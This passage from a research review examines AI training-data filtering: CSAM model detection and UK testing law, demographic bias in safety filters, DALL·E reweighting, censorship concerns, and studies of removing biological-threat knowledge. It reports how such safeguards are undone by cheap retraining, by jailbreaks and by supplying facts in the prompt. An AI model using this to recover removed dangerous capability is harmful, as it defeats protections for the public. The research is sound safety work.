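The method also covers less than the press release suggests. It finds adaptors trained directly on abusive material, but it doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise from combining two innocent-looking adaptors or merging models. The researchers also didn't use it to test whether a general image generator can produce CSAM without an adaptor, which a developer needs to know to judge whether cleaning a training set worked.

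*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) is another attempt to identify these adaptors from their files. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), published in November, still lists detecting such models without generating images as an open problem. It adds that a test that does this could spare investigators from seeing the images and provide evidence that somebody built a model for an illegal purpose. According to *Position*, hardly anyone has studied models that generate video, and researchers who search for models trained on CSAM may face legal risk.

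### The UK's law on authorised testing

The United Kingdom is changing the law so that selected organisations can test image generators directly. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were legally blocked from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or faced serious legal risk for doing so, and therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* adds that most companies had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

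Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create a defence for authorised testers. Ministers have to write regulations, Parliament has to approve a draft, and the government must then authorise each tester. Anyone who prompts a model for CSAM without that authorisation has no protection from section 111, so a developer should have both the regulations and its own authorisation before starting.

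The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, and is helping to design rules to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The candidates include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults made without their consent.

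The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator adapted for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. Once it is, a laboratory that accepts a suspect adaptor for examination could break the law just by having it. For this reason, the list of offences that the testing defence can cover includes this one.

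Section 111 defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or could be used to create it. This definition covers image generators but doesn't appear to cover filters, so a developer who wanted to keep abusive images to measure how many its filter misses would still have no defence. A British authorisation also gives no protection in the United States.

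Authorised testing suits developers, who could use it to learn before release whether a general model can produce CSAM, while Gaussian probing suits a hosting site that receives thousands of adaptors a day from strangers. Neither approach covers what happens on a private computer, and AISI warns that checks before release can't fully prevent the misuse of open-weight models.

### Classifier examples, preference pairs and retrieval collections

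The question of what an item is for also applies to auxiliary datasets and preference data, and the answers lead to different rules.

For a safety classifier's training set, the developer can use the same coverage table, with cells for harmless lookalikes such as reporting pages. Each cell has two counts, one for training items and one for test items. No item should appear in both sets, and copies of the same forum post should stay in one set. It is safer to divide the data by source, so that all posts from one website go into the same set. Otherwise the classifier may do well in the test because it has learned one site's style.

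With preference data, the developer should filter pairs and not single answers. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs | Filter on single answers | Filter on the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Harmful | 400 | Removes | Keeps |
| Harmful | Harmful | 300 | Removes | Removes |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 300 | Keeps | Keeps |

The first filter deletes every pair that could teach the model to prefer a safe answer to a harmful one. The second keeps those 400 pairs and removes the 300 in which both answers are bad, the kind that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. Deleting those pairs also removes their requests, which are probably the most difficult in the set. Having someone write an acceptable answer to each request would keep them in the dataset.

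Because a model doesn't train on its retrieval collection, a developer can filter the live collection as strictly as the product requires. The developer also has to test what the system does when a harmful document gets through, and can do this by planting harmful documents in a separate copy of the collection and asking questions that should retrieve them. The copy needs the same protection as any other test set, and it should have a different address from the live collection so that nobody connects the chatbot to the test copy by mistake.

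## What is removed by mistake, and whom does that affect?

A filter's false positives are seldom random. When many of the wrongly removed pages are by or about the same group of people, a model trained on the rest has less material on those people and fewer examples of how they write. If the filter instead wrongly removed 1% of acceptable web pages at random, the loss would hardly affect the model.

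### The C4 word list

The best-known evidence comes from C4, which was filtered with a list of obscene terms originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

Researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identities they searched for, mentions of sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage, presumably removed because "sex" is on the list. Most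 of the sampled pages were therefore the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

The researchers also sorted documents by variety of English, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The gap is large, but the dialect classifier is unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 documents that the same classifier had selected. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of documents where the classifier's confidence was 50–60%, but in only 23% where it was above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for a mixed set of documents,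 more than half of which may not be in the dialect at all. The direction of the finding probably holds, because all the grammatical features that a separate tool detects, such as "he be driving", became rarer after filtering with the word list.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters that use trained models. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American text than white mainstream text. However, the test used documents that the dialect classifier rated at 80% or higher, and in that range their annotators had found the dialect in fewer than a third of C4 documents. Some of the filters may therefore have been reacting to text that wasn't in the dialect, such as lists of rappers.

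### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026) is a broader audit of four pretraining filters and three guardrail models. The filters are the C4 word list (from Shutterstock), the HateBase word list, Dolma's fastText classifier and HateBERT. The guardrails are Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which uses the SALAD-Bench taxonomy. The researchers ran all seven on sentences from about 103,000 English web pages. They used software to find words for gender and nationality, and the names of people whose gender and birthplace are in Wikidata.

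The systems often disagreed. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed best, with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard's kappas with those two were only 0.34 and 0.30, lower than their kappas of about 0.50 with the Shutterstock list. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

The guardrails also checked 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged and classified 1.5% to 4.2% of them as unsafe, depending on the guardrail. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters is meant to detect. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent illegal acts (24.0%) and politically sensitive topics (22.8%). MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences under "representation and toxicity", a subject that three of the filters target. The researchers count all this as harm that the filters miss, but some of it may be false alarms, since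 human readers rejected most of the guardrails' verdicts in a later part of the audit.

The next table gives the percentage of mentions of each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 66.9 |
| HateBase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Dolma fastText | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
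| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 18.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But HateBase flagged transgender mentions less often, because its slurs are aimed at other groups, and two of the guardrails flagged non-binary mentions less often than mentions of men.

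The researchers say that at least one of the four filters had already flagged each sentence behind the table, so the shares are not the rates at which the filters would remove ordinary text. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, and the filters together flag 400 of the first group and 800 of the second. With the shares in the table, the Shutterstock list would remove 307 sentences about transgender people and 388 about cisgender people, so it would remove fewer about transgender people despite its higher share for them. The evidence that filters remove women's mentions more often is stronger, because the word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested also did so on sentences that nobody had preselected.

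The description doesn't quite fit the published figures either. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The sample may include some unflagged sentences, which would make the rates even harder to interpret.

### The Central American figures

The audit's most extreme results are for regions of the world.

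| Region mentioned | Shutterstock list | HateBase list | Dolma fastText | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Northern America | 64.7 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 61.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The paper reports 9,975 sentences for 17 regions but no separate count for Central America. The HateBase figure of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences for that region, because even one flagged sentence in a smaller set would round to a higher percentage. So the result is based on more than a few sentences, though they could all come from a few websites.

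The paper also doesn't list the words that set off the filters. A list of mostly sexual terms matched nearly every sentence, while the list of slurs matched almost none. The sentences most likely come from pornography or escort advertising that uses nationalities as labels, perhaps with the same lines repeated many times. If so, the filters were reacting to sexual content rather than to the region. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so repeated text would make the result look more certain than it is. Somebody would need to read the sentences before the figures could be used to predict how these filters would treat a news report from Guatemala.

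### What human readers would keep

Two linguistics undergraduates interning on the research team read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They could add an explanation of what harm might come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 times). Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. They also wanted to keep political viewpoints (54 times) and material that represents a particular group (37 times). They were divided on sex work. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as goods, but recommended keeping 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, so that sex workers would remain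 visible in the data.

These results don't show that nine in ten removals are mistakes, because the researchers chose sentences that overrepresent disagreement between the systems, which leaves out many of the clearest cases. Suppose the filters flag 1,000 sentences. Of these, 600 are plain pornography, and readers would keep 10% of them. The other 400 are disputed, and readers would keep 90% of them. A sample of only the disputed sentences would suggest that readers would keep 90% of all flagged sentences, but the true figure is 42%.

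The two readers agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which is moderate. Two students can't represent the groups concerned, and the sample is entirely in English. The paper also doesn't break down their verdicts by group, so it's unclear whether flagged sentences about transgender people were acceptable more often than those about anyone else, which is what a developer would most need to know.

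### How an identity word raises a score

With a trained classifier, the trouble can start in the examples. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined an early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw that gave a high score to "I am a gay man". It had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, Bayes' rule gives

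P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the comments with the word were toxic, compared with about one in ten overall. With so few harmless examples, the classifier learned to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. "Atheist" was about as common in toxic comments as in others, so its presence didn't indicate toxicity.

Labels can add another bias. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compares how LGBTQ raters and a control group labelled the same comments. In one comment, the writer feared for the gay members of their family, and 80% of the control group but none of the LGBTQ raters called it toxic. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all the LGBTQ raters but none of the control group called it toxic. A classifier trained on the control group's labels for such comments would remove those like the first and keep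 those like the second.

People whose text is removed by mistake may end up with a model that handles their language worse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measures how well language models predict harmless text after treatments to reduce toxicity. One treatment, which steers a trained model as it writes, doubled perplexity (higher is worse) on white-aligned English but quadrupled it on tweets that mention minorities. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because a steered model has still learned from the text a filter would have removed.

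### Testing, thresholds and extra text

A developer can test for this bias with sentence templates. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 examples by putting identity words into harmless sentences, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything", and into abusive ones. They then compared the false positive rates for each word. They also used an invented example to show why a separate AUC for each group can hide the problem. The classifier in that example had an AUC of 0.93 on comments about tall, average and short people taken separately, but 0.79 on all of them together, because it scored all the comments about short people too high.

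Templates are short and artificial, so a developer also needs real pages whose authors are known. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, where people state their occupation and location. One common set of quality rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but 16% of counsellors'. The paper tested quality and language filters, but a developer could run a safety filter on the same sites. The method works less well for race or gender, which fewer people state. Any test by group should count misses as well as false positives, since OpenAI's CSAM classifier missed abuse of Black children.

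Classifiers that use context are clearly better than word lists. Llama Guard and MD-Judge, for instance, passed the sentence about warts. But the audit gives little reason to expect that context alone will remove the differences between groups, because all three guardrails can use context and still flagged mentions of transgender people more often.

Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for text that mentions a particular group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) provides some support for this. In its tests, the classifier scored harmless text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" too high, but it could still separate toxic from harmless text within each group. If all pages that mention gay people score 0.2 too high, raising their threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would cancel the error. But if only the harmless pages score too high,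 the higher threshold would also let through more abuse of gay people. Separate thresholds are also impractical for dialects while the dialect classifier is wrong so often.

Adding harmless examples to the classifier's training data is better supported. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity words most associated with abuse. They measured bias as the sum, over all the identity words, of the gap between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9, a useful gain, though most of the bias remained. Adding the same number of random passages left the total slightly higher, at 77.7. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

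A developer could also add replacement text to the corpus itself, but suitable text is hard to find. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these texts were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Adding more such text would teach a model a caricature of the dialect. The annotators, all native speakers, also agreed no more than chance would predict on which texts reinforced stereotypes, so asking one member of a community would not be enough to decide whether a text does. Recorded conversations are more natural, but few are available online.

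### Reweighting the images for DALL·E 2

When suitable replacements are scarce, a developer can give more weight to the data the filter kept. OpenAI did this in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2, after removing violent and sexual pictures from the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company preferred to remove too much, since it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

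OpenAI's filters also removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less. When prompted with "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data drew mostly men, and one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the web has more sexualised pictures of women than of men, and that its classifiers were also biased.

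In OpenAI's simplified example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image *x* the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

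If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The method works only if this classifier is fairly weak. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes. It would then rate all the remaining images as equally likely to have survived, so they would all get the same weight and the weighting would have no effect. A weaker classifier detects only that images broadly like the removed ones have become rarer, and OpenAI deliberately used a simple one.

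After reweighting, the change in the frequency of both words was about 1%. Caption words are a rough measure, but OpenAI also rechecked its earlier examples and found that the model's pictures were closer to those of the unfiltered model. Reweighting only changes how much the remaining pictures count, so it can't restore anything that the filter removed completely, as it would if it removed every picture of breastfeeding. It was also meant only to undo the filter's effect, so men would still dominate the pictures of chief executives, as they did in the unfiltered model.

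For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser general filters for sex and violence, combined with narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The change kept more pictures of women in the training data, though OpenAI doesn't say how many. Changing the filters seems the better solution where a developer has the resources to build the narrower ones, because it avoids some mistaken removals instead of compensating for them.

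### Filtering as censorship

Some people deliberately remove text because of whom it represents. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for making AI safer also help governments and companies suppress facts and opinions. Filtering pretraining data takes more computing power and expertise than other methods, but it has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless somebody supplies it later. A more accurate filter is also more useful to a censor, since word lists can remove particular names and events, and trained classifiers can remove a whole viewpoint.

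The main example is China, where companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate "core socialist values", according to a 2024 report in the Financial Times. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Western models have given censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text in that script has already been censored.

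Developers can reply that a government that wants to control AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and that its censors had keyword lists long before anyone filtered data for safety. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the point about bans and oppose stopping alignment research, because unsafe models also cause harm. But a ban on foreign models doesn't determine what domestic models learn, so better filters could still help a censor.

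A developer can also keep its criteria narrow, leave political opinion out of them, and let independent auditors inspect what it removes. Ball and Hackemann recommend such audits, along with public tests for suppressed information and enough competing models that no single company's choices prevail. They concede that disclosure rules do little when the state is the censor. These measures are more useful against carelessness or a company's private agenda.

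Carelessness may be the more common problem in democracies. In the 2026 audit, all three guardrails marked as unsafe a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. The sentence is partisan, and a reader may well find it objectionable, but one annotator saw its removal as the loss of a political point of view. A developer who reused Qwen3Guard to clean a corpus and didn't exclude its category for politically sensitive topics would remove political text even if no government had asked for it.

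## Does removing dangerous knowledge make a model safer?

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model altogether, which makes it useful both to censors and to developers who don't want a model to help with a biological weapon. Safety training only teaches a model to refuse, so the knowledge stays in its parameters, where a jailbreak or further training can bring it out. The research group EleutherAI, introducing *Deep Ignorance*, argues that such training can work at best while people use the model through its developer's own service. Filtering could in principle leave no dangerous knowledge to extract. Whether that makes the model safer depends on how much ordinary science the filter also removes and how easily someone can put the missing knowledge back.

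### Ignorance of biological threats

The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without documents related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. The first keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a list of specialist terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. These make up 91.58% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small transformer, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, classifies the rest as keep or remove. This stage took 0.83% as much computation as training one of the models.

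The researchers built two filters from the word list and the classifier. The "strong" filter uses only the word list and removes every document it flags, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for most of the training, but adds the classifier in the final phase, when the model trains on a smaller set of better documents. This reduces the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Nearly all the filtering decisions therefore depended on the word list alone, and the researchers accepted many false positives to keep the number of misses low.

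All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To test them, the researchers used WMDP's proxy questions on biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, when random guessing would score 25%. They therefore made two stricter versions:

- The first version keeps 868 multiple-choice questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone.
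- The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The researchers measure how probable the model finds each answer separately.

The filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered model on the first version and no better than guessing on the second. Circuit breaking, a competing method, lowered scores on the first version slightly more than filtering did. It uses extra training after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering had no noticeable effect on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

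The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the models by retraining them on about 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Any model could go through similar retraining when a company adapts it for its own use. Retraining on the Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

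Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they lacked the facts but could still understand the abstracts. A model with a search tool could presumably look up the missing information and use it in the same way. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, and models with both safeguards did best across the attacks. But no combination of safeguards held up against retraining combined with information supplied in the prompt.

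The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, using rewritten versions of the removed papers. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These models were small, and weak even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. The results therefore don't show how filtering affects a model that can reason through a problem.

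### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents loses a lot of harmless text. Suppose a 1,000-token biography includes 40 tokens on its subject's illness and treatment. A filter meant to remove medical text can either keep the biography, letting the model learn from those 40 tokens, or delete it and lose the other 960. According to research cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

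Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, who wrote that paper, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject worth keeping. Radford had already seen how little text a model needs when GPT-2 picked up some French from English web pages that happened to quote a few French phrases.

They tried two ways to filter tokens. Language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the parameters based on those predictions. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its predictions of them don't affect the parameters. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal leaves gaps in the text, but masking may let the model learn something about medicine from the medical tokens it still reads.

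Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers found features in an existing language model that respond to medical content, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens that also activated these features, to cover whole phrases. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the full corpus.

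The researchers compared the two kinds of filter by varying the threshold and training a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than the other filter did.

They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown. A 30-fold slowdown means an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation predicts medical text equally well. At the largest size, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

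These numbers can also be expressed as model sizes. The experiments used more text for larger models, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, document filtering made the largest model about as good at medical text as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, and token removal made it about as good as one with 20 million parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure apparently extends the trend beyond the models they trained. It is therefore less certain than the 30-fold figure, but the gap between the methods is too large to be explained by errors in the calculation.

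Other tests support the ranking. After token filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their answers to common health questions were often false or repetitive, and a language model judge rated them about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

To test whether a model that knows no medicine would be bad at refusing medical questions, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse those questions while still answering others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That would be enough for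 one forbidden subject, but such a model would have trouble treating two forbidden subjects differently.

Token filtering depends on good labels. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more tokens, but this somewhat weakened the model's other knowledge. Medicine is also unusually easy to filter because it has its own vocabulary and plenty of labelled text. A filter for dangerous chemistry would have to separate it from ordinary chemistry that uses the same words.

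### Protein models

Developers have already filtered the training data of models that work with biological sequences. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its DNA training data, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the risk is greatest with open-weight models such as Evo 2.

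In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) measured how long this protection lasts. They trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available sequences and others on datasets without viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, but still removed only 4.8% of the entries.

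In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the score measured how closely these rankings matched laboratory results. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Proteins | Gain from smallest to largest model, unfiltered | Same gain, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

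Filtering viral proteins out of the training data hurt larger models more, because making a model bigger then brought only about a third of the usual improvement on viral proteins. It still brought nearly all of the usual improvement on other proteins. Below 650 million parameters, filtering had no clear effect on this test. Most of the average loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, and filtering changed little for several other families.

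The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the removed sequences, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The model with 3 billion parameters cost the most to retrain. It needed 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU, or $47–79 at $4 an hour, to predict viral sequences as well as the unfiltered model. The retrained models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this is unlikely to matter to someone who wants to use them for viral proteins.

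The cost of restoring the removed knowledge rose with model size, from about $1 at 150 million parameters to about $15 at 650 million, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large as their biggest would cost $5,000–8,000. Nobody has tested that, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

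They leave out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable because most of these sequences are public. When they removed only some viral families, the models got worse mostly on those families, so the models could not infer the missing families from the rest. This is encouraging for the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed, because an attacker would need the restricted data to restore what a model lacks.

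### Suppressing knowledge during training

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject, but it doesn't make the subject hard to learn later. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tried to make later learning harder with a method they call DETER. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained the model on the rest in the usual way, making the next token in each text more probable. After every 50 of these steps, they took one step that made the text of some removed documents less probable.

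They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. DETER needed three times as much as filtering alone with 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much with about 1 billion. The suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one. It did worse at biology questions, though the drop was much smaller than in medicine.

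Both amounts of training data are tiny in absolute terms. The largest model recovered from ordinary filtering after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and from DETER after 2.09 million. Training on 2.09 million tokens would take about half a minute on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

Here, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering, while 305 million were not enough in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered when it predicts the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does, and a model can pick up the style of such papers without learning much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* measured recovery with questions that require facts. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one after a longer attack, but by then it was no worse than a model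 trained with token filtering.

### Relative cost and absolute cost

Even if filtering is more durable than every other available safeguard, an attacker with very little money may still be able to undo it.

| Study | Model size | Relative finding | Absolute cost of the retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Over 10 times as resistant as earlier safeguards | About $50 of GPU time, for partial recovery |
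| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Larger models cost more to restore | $47–79, for almost full recovery |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 20 times as resistant as filtering alone | About half a minute on one GPU |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard costs $50. "Reversing" slightly overstates the result, because the attack in *Deep Ignorance* didn't bring the filtered models level with the unfiltered one. But the attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and a determined person could continue it, as *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges. Anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, at little extra cost.

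The advantage of filtering over unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, also varies with the filtering method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a leading unlearning method was 13 times easier to undo than token removal, but only 1.5 times easier to undo than document filtering.

An attacker needs good data as well as GPU time, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that data may be the main obstacle, since the makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than harmless substitutes. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models. Also, only one person has to restore a model's knowledge, because they can then upload the result for everyone else to download for free.

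Filtering makes an open-weight model safer against people who would give up after asking a question, or who can't retrain a model. It protects much less against a small team with relevant documents and a few hundred dollars. Which of these matters more depends on who is likely to attempt an attack, and experiments on models can't measure that.

### Jerry Wei and Kyle O'Brien on frontier models

Companies that keep their models on their own servers have options besides filtering, and Anthropic decided against filtering out knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse there, explained why in a post on X. He began with an argument for filtering, which is that the company could worry less about jailbreaks or stolen parameters if its model knew little about a dangerous subject.

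But removing only information directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do their own research with tools. Anthropic also tried filtering that kind of data, but it did not give enough assurance.

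This view is more negative than Anthropic's 2025 study suggests, which reported a 33% reduction in weapons-related ability without significant losses elsewhere. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a model can lose a third of its score on a test and still be dangerous.

Wei prefers Anthropic's guardrails to filtering because the company can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas a filter's mistakes stay in the model until the next training run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the current guardrails and states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

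O'Brien welcomed the post but thought that it left out too much to settle the matter. He wanted to know:

- how much dangerous ability the models lost for each loss in neighbouring science
- whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful
- whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained on extra safe data afterwards
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts
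- whether Anthropic ran all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

O'Brien says that in his own project, replacing the removed documents with general biology prevented most of the loss in harmless knowledge. A company that deleted documents without replacing them with similar material could overestimate how much harmless scientific knowledge a model has to lose when its data is filtered.

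These are fair questions, and Anthropic has not published the experiments behind Wei's account. But O'Brien's evidence is also limited. It comes from a much smaller model and from exam-style questions, and knowing facts is only part of carrying out a difficult project. Wei's argument about tools is also hard to dismiss, because the filtered models in O'Brien's experiment could use information in the prompt.

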